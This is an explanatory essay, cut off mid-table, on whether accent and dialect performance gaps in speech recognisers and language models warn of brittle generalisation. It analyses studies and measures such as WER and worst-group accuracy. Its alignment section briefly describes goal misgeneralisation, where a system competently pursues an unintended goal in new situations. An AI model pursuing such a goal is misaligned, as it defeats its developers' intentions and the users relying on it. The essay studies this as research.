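# Subgroup performance gaps as an early signal of brittle generalisation

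## What a subgroup gap is, and why it might be a warning

Automatic speech recognition software learns from examples to convert recorded speech into text. It is used in dictation tools, voice assistants and captioning services, and it works better for some people than for others. A *subgroup* is a part of the population of speakers, writers or inputs that shares an attribute, such as an accent (a way of pronouncing a language), a dialect (which also differs in grammar and vocabulary) or an age band. A *subgroup gap* is the difference in a system's measured performance between two subgroups, or between one subgroup and the average. Fairness researchers study these gaps because they harm the people for whom the system works less well. Some researchers have suggested that a gap may also be an early sign that a system has learned its task in a fragile way and will fail in other unfamiliar conditions.

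NVIDIA's Canary topped the OpenASR leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, with about 5 errors per 100 words. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran it on recordings of people reading set English texts aloud. Its error rate was nearly double the leaderboard figure for speakers with accents influenced by Cantonese or by Nkore, a language of Uganda. The leaderboard and the accent recordings come from different collections, so some of that difference could lie in the material. But the accent collection also includes mainstream US speakers, whom recognisers often transcribe with almost no errors. Ten errors per 100 words is still a usable transcript for many purposes, but nobody could have learned of the gap from the ranking.

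A gap in speech recognition can do the speaker concrete harm. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), a Deaf Indigenous woman alleges that the software company Intuit denied her a promotion after an automated video interview. She had worked there for several years and had received good feedback on her communication. The complaint argues that the interview software was unlikely to recognise her speech accurately. HireVue, which supplied the software, has denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). Harms of this kind are reason enough to close a gap, even if it predicts nothing else.

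### Measuring a gap

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A scoring program aligns the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the substitutions $S$ (a wrong word in place of the right one), the deletions $D$ (a missing word) and the insertions $I$ (a word that nobody spoke). With $N$ for the number of words actually spoken,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

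Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the blue forms to my sister before Friday", and the recogniser returns "please send the blue farms to sister before on Friday". "Farms" is a substitution, the missing "my" is a deletion and "on" is an insertion. The WER is (1 + 1 + 1)/10, or 30%. (It can exceed 100%, because insertions add errors without adding to $N$.)

WER counts every word equally, so a lost "my" raises it as much as a lost "not". Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) argue in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that WER therefore misses damage to meaning, and that it also obscures what they call the "diversity tax", the extra burden that recognition failures place on marginalised and atypical speakers.

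Averaging can also hide a subgroup gap. If 100 speakers each say the same number of words, and 90 of them have a WER of 5% while the other 10 have a WER of 30%, the overall WER is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. That looks respectable, but the smaller group's WER is 25 percentage points higher than the larger group's, or six times as high.

Differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions. If two groups' error rates rise from 5% and 10% to 20% and 30%, the difference between them doubles while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) reports both for this reason, and uses the word error rate of the worst-served group as its primary measure. For systems that sort inputs into categories, the equivalent is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any subgroup.

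### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A recogniser learns by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs come close to the right answers on a large body of examples, the *training data*. Engineers then score it on *test data* that they kept out of training. When both sets come from the same source, the test inputs are *in-distribution*, and a good score means only that the system copes with more of the same. Inputs from a different source are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets later is a *distribution shift*, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, express as an inequality between two probability distributions. In simplified notation,

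$$P_s(X, Y) \neq P_t(X, Y).$$

Here $X$ is the input (such as a recording) and $Y$ is the right answer (the words in it). $P_s$ gives the probability of each pair of $X$ and $Y$ in the source, where the training data comes from, and $P_t$ gives it in the target, where people will use the system.

Training normally minimises the average error over all $n$ examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

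where $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong output. A group that supplies 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in this sum. The model can often reduce the total further by improving slightly on the majority than by learning the small group properly, and a subgroup gap can follow from nothing more than that. Whether the small group then counts as unfamiliar data is less obvious than it looks. An accent that is absent from training is OOD, whereas one that is merely rare there and common in use is a case of *subpopulation shift*, in which the subgroups stay the same and only their proportions change.

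Gaps can also come from a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but stops doing so when conditions change. Liu and colleagues use a standard example from image recognition. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in nearly all its training photographs the waterbirds appear against water and the landbirds against land. The classifier can score well using only the background, but it then mislabels waterbirds on land. Average accuracy stays high as long as such pictures are rare, while accuracy on the subgroup "waterbirds on land" collapses. The subgroup gap here warns of a wider failure, because the same fault will appear when waterbirds are photographed in new places.

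*Brittle generalisation* means that a model performs well on familiar data, but only under conditions that may not hold elsewhere. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) describes brittleness as working well within some bounds and poorly outside them, but doubts that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, are certain to do either. Lohn points to tests of Deep Speech 2, an early neural speech recogniser, on accented and noisy speech as a step towards measuring brittleness, though its makers did not design their experiment for that purpose.

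### Why alignment researchers worry about unfamiliar situations

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend and respect human values. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, say it concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. Developers can train and test a system only in situations they have thought to construct, and it will encounter others in use. A system that behaved well in every test may therefore behave badly later, and if it has real power and little supervision, its first failure may do serious harm. For this reason, Ji and colleagues make learning under distribution shift one of their four areas of alignment research. One failure they consider is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, an unintended goal that looked right in training.

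Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and colleagues described this worry in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for technical safety research. One of their examples is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. Another is a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and goes on using them in an office. They want a system that meets unfamiliar data to perform well often, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or call for human help. Confident error is the more dangerous fault, because a safety check that relies on a learned model can fail without anyone noticing.

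That paper uses both the recogniser and the robot as illustrations, but treating a measurement on the recogniser as evidence about the robot requires an argument.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that subgroup gaps are an early signal of dangerous failures needs all of the following:

1. The gap is real and not an artefact of measurement.
2. It comes from a failure to generalise.
3. The same weakness causes failures under other distribution shifts, so the gap predicts them.
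4. What holds for capabilities, such as transcribing speech, also holds for goals and for safety training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's standards.
5. The gap shows early and cheaply enough to act on.

Premise 1 can fail because of the recordings. If one group had worse microphones or read harder sentences, an unbiased recogniser would still score worse on that group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder for machines to recognise, affects 1 in 20 men in a test set but only 1 in 100 women. The recogniser will then appear worse for men.

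Even a real gap may not be a fault in what the model has learned. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) observes that people who break results down by subgroup usually read a difference in performance as a difference in the quality of the model. That assumption fails where one group's inputs are harder for any listener. Premise 2 does have some early support from engineers. In *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Amodei and colleagues regarded their accent tests as partly a measure of the "breadth and quality" of their training data. A gap caused by too little data for one accent is a failure to generalise, though perhaps a very local one.

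Premise 3 is the argument's largest inference, and it depends heavily on how local the fault behind the gap is. Many New Zealanders pronounce "bed" in a way that Americans hear as "bid". A recogniser that draws the line between the two vowels where Americans do will fail New Zealanders, but an engineer can't learn from that fault how the system copes with a noisy street. Another recogniser might rely on a few delicate acoustic cues that happen to be clear in studio recordings of Americans. New accents and street noise would both disturb those cues, so its accent gap would be a symptom of a general weakness, even though the gap could be identical to the first recogniser's.

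Moving from skills to goals is a different kind of step. A speech recogniser that makes many errors on an accent is still doing the job its makers intended, only badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, explicitly distinguishes robustness under changed conditions from having an appropriate objective. A system could transcribe every accent perfectly and still have the wrong goal, so Premise 4 needs evidence other than word errors.

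As for premise 5, a signal is of little use as a warning if it appears only after release or is no easier to obtain than a direct test for the failure. Cheng and colleagues present their measures as first steps towards a framework for auditing recognisers before deployment, so at least some researchers think such measures can be taken early enough.

### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim that a subgroup gap signals brittle generalisation can be read in two ways. On the *weak reading*, the gap is real and is one case of poor generalisation. This is mostly a matter of classification, and it could be true even if the system failed only that subgroup, and only under those conditions. On the *strong reading*, which is the only one that makes the gap a warning, a gap also predicts different failures on inputs unrelated to the subgroup.

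The strong reading is also harder to test than it first appears, because a poor model tends to do badly at everything. Across a mixed bag of good and bad recognisers, large accent gaps might well go together with failures in noise, and this would establish only that the bad recognisers are bad. A useful gap has to add something to the average score that developers already have. Let $A$ be a model's average score on familiar data, $G$ its subgroup gap and $F$ its failure rate under some unrelated shift. The strong reading requires that, among models with the same $A$, those with a larger $G$ have a larger $F$:

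$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid A, G] \ \text{ increases with } G.$$

For alignment, $F$ would have to count things like broken refusals or unintended goals instead of wrong words.

### Who has proposed the link

The idea is about as old as technical work on AI safety. In *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Conn, 2016), Amodei says he came to the subject after seeing speech recognisers perform very well on unaccented American speakers against a clean background and "terribly" on accented or noisy speech. He thought it was bad to deploy systems that fail unpredictably. He treated the accent failure as an example of brittleness, but did not propose using the size of the gap to forecast anything. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) similarly describes racial bias in some AI systems as one form in which distribution shift appears.

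The fullest treatment is the survey by Liu and colleagues. They pair particular kinds of distribution shift with particular safety problems, and look for cases where a method for handling the shift also serves the safety goal, or where the two problems are formally similar enough that methods for either can be applied to the other. However, their "AI safety" consists of security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", by which they mean broad access to AI and AI research. Because this definition includes fairness, it makes a subgroup gap a safety problem without any prediction being involved. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) likewise treats fairness, robustness and generalisation as views of one underlying problem, but with a formal framework. *FairSAM* (2025), a study of image classifiers, describes the need to address robustness and fairness together as a gap in AI safety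 research.

Some advocates of better data governance go further and say that bias is itself a robustness failure. They argue that skewed data produces a brittle model, which is unsafe because attackers can exploit its weak points and because its distorted representation of the world will corrupt decisions at scale. This is a version of the strong reading, but it assumes that the brittleness extends beyond the people whom the data misrepresents.

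Other writers want to bring the AI safety and ethics research communities together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, argue that a safe system must be just and that a just system must be robust and controllable. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that safety cannot be achieved while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed, and that racial harm belongs within the field's scope. Their claim is about whom safety research should protect, and someone could fully accept it and still doubt that an accent gap predicts any other failure.

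Safety and ethics researchers have mostly worked separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from the two fields, published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from the same years and identified 2,182 as safety research. Eight of those mention race, and none makes it a central subject.

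## Accent gaps in speech recognition

Many later studies of accent gaps start from the results of *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER across the five systems was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The companies have since updated their products, so these figures are out of date. But the study's method and the later objections are directly relevant to premise 1, that a gap is real and not an artefact of measurement.

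The Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a collection of interviews with people who use African American English (AAE) to varying degrees. AAE is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The white speakers came from a similar collection in California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and selected 2,141 from each group, with similar distributions of speaker age, gender and snippet length, so neither age nor gender could explain the gap in error rates. All five systems had the gap. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had an error rate of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The averages also understate how often a transcript was useless. More than half the words were wrong, too many for almost anyone to use the text, in 23%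 of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Was the trouble in the sound or in the wording? Recognisers of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the previous ones. Koenecke and colleagues looked at wording first. Between 98% and 99% of the words that each group spoke were in the recognisers' vocabularies, so missing words could not explain much. They then measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of reasonable continuations that a language model sees at each point in a sentence. For a sequence of words $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

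$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, \dots, x_1)\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after the ones before it. A lower value means that the text is easier to predict. The companies' own language models were not available, so the researchers used public ones. With GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers. On wording alone, then, the Black speakers should have been slightly *easier* to transcribe. This is a little surprising, because GPT-2 did favour standard grammar: "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". The likely reason is that the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words.

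The more direct test used 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both happened to say. Even with identical words, the WER was about twice as high for the Black speakers (13% against 7% with Microsoft's system). Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because they were trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

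Grammar may still play a part. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied the habitual "be" of African American English (AAE), as in "she be working" (she usually works). They ran two recognisers on more than 100 hours of AAE. Both did worse on the habitual "be" than on other uses of the word, according to the literature review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022).

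### Old tapes and new recordings

Comparing identical phrases controls for the words spoken, but the microphones, rooms and regions still differed. The interviews from Princeville, a small and almost entirely Black town in North Carolina, were on cassette tapes from 2004, while all the others were digital. Koenecke and colleagues noted this and thought it unlikely to affect their main results.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested that in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, using Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Whisper's WER was 56% on the Princeville tapes. It was 29% on 316 utterances from a documentary whose crew had interviewed Princeville residents in much the same manner but with professional equipment. That is close to the 25% to 27% that Whisper scored on digital interviews with Black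 speakers in Georgia. Li and colleagues call the problem "confounding by provenance". The places where people speak differently are also the places where they were recorded differently, so comparing places mixes the two effects.

This is a serious objection to the Princeville figures, but it does less damage to the overall finding. People may speak more carefully for a film than in a long interview at home, and Li and colleagues list speaking style as something still to investigate. They also found that language models they trained on the other sites predicted the Princeville transcripts poorly, which shows that the language in those transcripts was unusual. They had no white speakers to compare with, so they couldn't measure how much of the racial gap would remain on equally good recordings.

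Koenecke and colleagues' data partly resolve this question. Their interviews from Washington, DC, were digital recordings from 2016, yet the median WER there was 31%, against 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. The interviews from Rochester, New York, were also digital recordings from 2016, but their median was only 20%. A linguist counted the AAE features in a sample of snippets from each place and found 0.088 per word in Washington, 0.047 in Rochester and 0.19 in Princeville. So WER rose with the amount of dialect even between Washington and Rochester, where neither set of interviews was on tape. However, digital recordings can still differ in quality, and the Black and white speakers came from opposite sides of the country.

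A study from Washington State removes both of those differences. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings of 16 long-term residents of the region, made under the same conditions. There were two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama (a Native American people). Everyone read words from a list inside the same frame, "write ___ today". The researchers ran four commercial systems on the recordings in 2022, with these word error rates:

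| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The gap between Black and white speakers remains, but it is 5 points instead of 16. The 11-point difference can't be attributed simply to bad recordings, because reading single words is a different task from conversation and the systems were newer. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's recogniser had the same WER for Black and white speakers, and Amazon's differed by only 2 points. With four speakers per group, one unusual voice could also change an average by a lot. The results are therefore fairly secure evidence of the gap's direction, but not of its size. *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic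 Speech Recognition* (Lai and Holliday, 2023), which examined whether speech rhythm was causing the errors, also confirmed a racial disparity on read speech.

### How a vowel becomes a wrong word

Scott and colleagues also traced errors to particular sounds. Many Americans, for example, pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike. A recogniser measures how much energy the voice has at each frequency, and the vowels of "pen" and "pin" normally produce different patterns. If most speakers in the training data keep the two vowels apart, the recogniser learns to link one pattern to "pen" and the other to "pin". When someone who pronounces them alike says "pen", the audio matches the pattern for "pin", and the recogniser can identify the right word only from the words around it. That context is probably enough in "lend me a pen", but not in "write pen today", where the recogniser writes "pin". Similarly,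 "caught" can be transcribed as "cot", and "test" pronounced without its final "t" as "tess".

For the African American speakers, errors correlated most strongly with vowel differences of this kind, such as merging "pen" and "pin", or keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct in a region where many people pronounce them alike. The researchers found these links by comparing the dictionary pronunciation of each word in the transcript with the sounds the speaker actually made. This comparison gives only a guess about what went wrong inside the recogniser, and they admit that the route from sound to spelling in modern systems is opaque. But they also examined the audio for 200 of the errors, and found the suspected sound in about 85% of the ones they had classed as phonetic.

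A misplaced vowel boundary, like the one that makes Americans hear a New Zealander's "bed" as "bid", is a very local fault. If that is the only fault, training on more audio from the affected speakers should fix it. Such training does help. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) uses a dialect classifier to select AAE recordings for extra training, which cut one recogniser's WER on AAE by 7.7% and the relative disparity by 38.9%. But in a study of Black and white tutors, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that extra training on Black speech reduced the gap but did not close it.

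Li and colleagues gave Whisper extra training on the interview collection, and its average WER on held-out interviews fell from 34% to 27%. They expected the retrained model to improve on the Princeville documentary too, which is from the same town and in the same dialect, but the WER rose from 29% to 82%. This was one training run tested on 316 utterances, and nobody has explained the rise, so it may reflect that run more than it reflects accents. Still, engineers who had checked only the interviews would have reported that they had narrowed a subgroup gap, without noticing that they had made the system more brittle.

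### Newer systems

Metzger and colleagues tested whether the gap shrinks as recognisers improve, using 16 systems that eight organisations released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight datasets, they compared the accent with the highest average WER to mainstream US English or, in one dataset, standard southern British English. The average gap in WER ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

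The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and neither is a clear success. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

The most striking figure is a rise of 65 percentage points in WER for speakers with Nkore-influenced accents. It compares two companies' systems, a version of OpenAI's Whisper and the next system by release date, Meta's MMS, so it doesn't mean that a single product got 65 points worse. Meta built MMS to cover over a thousand languages and reported that Whisper beat it on some standard tests. Someone who replaced that version of Whisper with MMS would still have seen WER rise by 65 points on Nkore-accented speech, and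 by much less on mainstream US speech.

Metzger and colleagues think this happens because developers check new systems against the accents in the standard tests. A developer will notice before release if a system has got worse at recognising mainstream US English, but can easily miss the same problem with Nkore-accented English. Metzger and colleagues' counts fit this explanation well, since only 12 of the 61 uses of test datasets in the developers' technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

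The study covers only 16 systems, so a slow improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance. It also uses the worst-recognised accent in each dataset, which makes the gap larger than it is for a typical accent. But other recent tests also indicate that the problem persists. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) contains 690 hours of speech with human transcripts, including six English accents and recordings of children and older adults. Leading models and commercial services did significantly worse in these difficult settings than on the usual tests.

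In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested Microsoft's Dutch recogniser in June 2024 and again in July 2025, on five groups of speakers and four types of speech. The later version was worse in 19 of the 20 combinations. Yet the gaps by age, gender and region hardly changed, and the gap between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed on three of the four types of speech. So a system can get worse for nearly everyone without its subgroup gaps widening.

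Zhang and colleagues tested 12 recognisers, nine from companies and three they had trained themselves. On read Dutch, all 12 did best on native teenagers, and the native speakers they did worst on were children. The largest gap for non-native speakers was 41 points, compared with 16 for age and 12 for gender. Regional accents mattered much less, except among older Dutch people from the south. Most of the non-native adults were near-beginners in Dutch, so their accents are probably only part of the difficulty.

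Zhang and colleagues also found that measured error rates depend on the length of the recordings. An earlier team had tested the same version of Whisper on the same Dutch collection and reported far fewer errors, mainly because they fed Whisper recordings several minutes long, while Zhang and colleagues fed it one utterance at a time. Longer recordings lowered the WER by about 12 points on average, which is as much as many accent gaps. Both teams found that Whisper did worse on children, older adults and non-native speakers than on native teenagers, so those gaps do not depend on recording length. The earlier team's finding that Whisper did better on women did not hold up.

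### Comparing machines with people

A recogniser might make more errors on children's speech simply because children are hard to understand. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and sometimes better. Recognisers can also match people in noise, as the University of Zurich reported in *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, though they need vastly more training data than people do.

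The Dutch comparison is preliminary, and it leaves out non-native speakers, who had the largest gaps in Zhang and colleagues' tests. For the groups it does cover, it weakens the case that a gap reveals a defect found only in machines. The gap is still real, since a child gets a worse transcript than a teenager. Human listeners are also not a neutral standard, because a Dutch listener may have heard little Flemish and would then be in much the same position as a recogniser with little Flemish in its training data.

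### From wrong words to wrong actions

Whether an accent gap matters in practice depends on which words the recogniser gets wrong. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) studied this at the British bank NatWest. They recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending and ran the recordings, both clean and with added noise and distortion, through 11 recogniser set-ups. A language model then turned each transcript into a *tool call*, a structured request to the bank's software with five fields, including the time period and the merchant. A tool call counted as correct only if every field was right.

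Across the set-ups, WER and the share of correct tool calls had a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), so WER is a good guide for choosing between recognisers. For Scottish speakers alone, however, the correlation was only −0.29, largely because of one set-up, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR that received the audio in one-second pieces. Its WER was 22% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. When the same model received whole recordings, its WER for Scottish speakers was 11%, slightly lower than for southern English speakers. The Scottish gap therefore came from how the engineers had connected the model, and a test on whole recordings would not have shown it.

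The results for Scottish customers are also better than the paper's framing suggests. They had a lower WER than southern English speakers in eight of the 11 set-ups. A mixed group of Northern Irish, Welsh, Mancunian, Yorkshire and Midlands speakers did worst on tool calls under most conditions.

Some errors did far more harm than their share of the WER would suggest. When a customer asked about the past year's spending at Tesco, a recogniser produced "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The assistant took no action, so the customer could at least try again. Transcribing "60" as "sixteen" or "six" is worse, because a customer who asks about 60 days of spending gets a confident answer about 16 or 6. By contrast, one set-up got half of all words wrong when other people were talking in the background, but still produced correct tool calls 67% of the time because it got most of the financial terms right.

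Ezema and colleagues found a similar knock-on effect in education. Software that rated the quality of tutors' talk was less accurate for Black tutors when it used machine transcripts. The Black tutors' talk was of higher quality on human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared on machine transcripts.

People also adapt to bad recognisers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Most said they constantly had to adjust to get voice technology to work, for example by switching dialect or exaggerating their pronunciation. A company that measured its accent gap on recordings from its own customers would probably underestimate it, because some of those customers would already be hiding their accents and others would have given up on the product.

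### Invented text

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent text with no basis in the recording, an error called *hallucination*. WER counts each invented word as an insertion, the same as a stray "on" or "the". Zhang and colleagues note that Koenecke and others observed hallucination in 2024 when Whisper transcribed speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder. A group could therefore face a different kind of error as well as more errors.

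Later systems still invent text. Zhang and colleagues tested their 12 recognisers on a Dutch man with severe dysarthria, which impairs control of the muscles used in speech, and all of them did very badly. The August 2025 version of Google's Chirp 2 was the most accurate of the 12 on every other test set but the least accurate on this man's speech, mainly because it invented so much text. An older Whisper model, large-V2, also hallucinated on his recordings, but most of the other systems did not hallucinate much. Because the test included only one speaker, the ranking could easily be different for someone else with the same condition.

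Whisper's next version, large-V3, made the fewest errors on the man's speech, but it still invented text. On long recordings of Dutch speakers without dysarthria, it hallucinated so much with one choice of settings that its WER exceeded 100%.

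## Dialect gaps in language models

Typed text avoids most of the recording problems that complicate the study of accents. Researchers can ask a *large language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, the same question in two dialects. If the two versions mean the same thing, a lower score in one dialect can't come from harder questions or worse recording equipment.

### One question in two dialects

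Here is an invented pair, in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that schools and institutions use, and in AAE:

- SAE: "Denise usually works four shifts a week, but she isn't taking any this week. How many will she work this week and next week together?"
- AAE: "Denise be working four shifts a week, but she ain't taking none this week. How many she gon' work this week and next week together?"

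The answer to both is four. A model that treated "ain't taking none" as a double negative would also count this week's shifts and answer eight.

Suppose a model answers $n$ such pairs. Let $n_S$ be the number of questions it gets right only in SAE, and $n_A$ the number it gets right only in AAE. The gap is

$$G = \frac{n_S - n_A}{n}.$$

Questions that it gets right in both dialects, or wrong in both, cancel out.

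Either people or software can write the AAE version. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 existing problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who do not speak AAE checked that no number or condition was missing. However, only one person rewrote each problem, and a rewriter can make a problem vaguer without noticing. Yang (2026) reused the collection, called ReDial, in *The Dialect Tax* and also found an outright mistake in a question about the "newman conway python_function", where an automatic replacement had overwritten the word "sequence".

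The usual software is Multi-VALUE, which applies grammar rules from eWAVE, a database of grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". It makes thousands of pairs with little effort, but its rules cover only grammar, and the results can read like caricature. For *DialectLLM* (2026), Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues asked linguists how common eWAVE's features are in their own native dialects, and the ratings agreed with the database for only 34% of features. An earlier system that used a language model to apply eWAVE's rules produced an Irish English sentence with "thou", which the Irish annotators called archaic.

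If rules produce text that nobody would write, failures on it are weak evidence about real users. For African American English (AAE), though, rule-made text seems to understate the problem. Lin and colleagues found that it lowered scores less than their human-written AAE did, even at the rules' most extreme settings. The rules may miss things that confuse models, such as the everyday phrase "wrap it up" in place of "encode". The human rewriters may also have made some problems harder.

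### How large the gaps are

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to convert multiple-choice questions into six dialects. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini (the "B" figures give a model's size in billions of parameters). They mainly looked at questions that a model had already answered correctly in SAE. On those, AAE and Singaporean English lowered accuracy by about 5 to 16 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. (Those are the ranges in the paper's text. Its table goes slightly higher, to 16.7 and 21.6 points, both for Gemma 2B in Singaporean English.)

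These figures make the disadvantage look bigger than it is. They cover only questions the model got right in SAE, so they include $n_S$ but leave out $n_A$ and can never show an advantage for AAE. Over all the MMLU questions, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in SAE and 34.2% in AAE. It lost 16% of its correct answers when the dialect changed, so it must have gained about as many, roughly five questions in a hundred each way. Guessing would score 25% on this test, so many of those correct answers were probably lucky, and any rewording might have changed them. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.3 points lower in AAE over all the questions, compared with 7.7 points lower on those it had got right in SAE.

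Pan and colleagues' choice is reasonable, because a model that can answer a question in SAE but not in dialect clearly fails the dialect's speakers. To detect brittleness, however, the two kinds of change should be counted separately. The sum $n_S + n_A$ measures how much a model's answers depend on wording, while the difference $n_S - n_A$ shows which group of speakers this disadvantages. On MMLU, for example, Gemma 2B's answers depended heavily on wording even though its AAE gap was zero.

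The human-written problems in ReDial produced larger overall gaps. Across 13 models, the average score fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE, and GPT-4o's fell from 83% to 72%. Most of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems, a fifth of the collection, where its score dropped from 78% to 31%. When Lin and colleagues told it to think step by step, its planning gap shrank to 10 points and its overall gap to 4. The overall gap can therefore depend heavily on one type of task and on how the model is prompted.

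Dialect also affects how models judge the tone of a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines 17,479 real tweets that an earlier project had attributed to African American accounts using location and network data. A language model translated each tweet into Standard American English (SAE) and then back into African American English (AAE), and six other models labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral. To separate the effect of dialect from that of bad translation, the study looked at "translation-stable" posts, where a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and native AAE speakers had found the back-translation natural. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts got a different label in SAE.

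The top of that range comes from two models, Llama-3.1-70B (48%) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (42%), which also often changed their labels between the two AAE versions of a post. They seem to be erratic labellers, and some of their posts will have counted as stable by luck. For the other four models the range is 13% to 21%. A changed label isn't always a mistake either. Turning "ain't nobody" into "no one" can take some of the force out of a sentence, and a back-translation can put it back, so a post could pass the stability check even though its SAE version was milder. (Dialect can affect the stereotypes that a model applies to a writer as well, but that is not a matter of misunderstanding the text.)

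### Following the gap through "The Dialect Tax"

Yang looked for the source of the gap at each stage of making and using a language model. The starting point was a corrected, multiple-choice version of ReDial with 1,200 pairs. Eight models answered the questions both with and without writing out their reasoning first:

| Model | SAE, with reasoning | AAE, with reasoning | Gap (points) | Gap without reasoning (points) |
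|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 2.4 |

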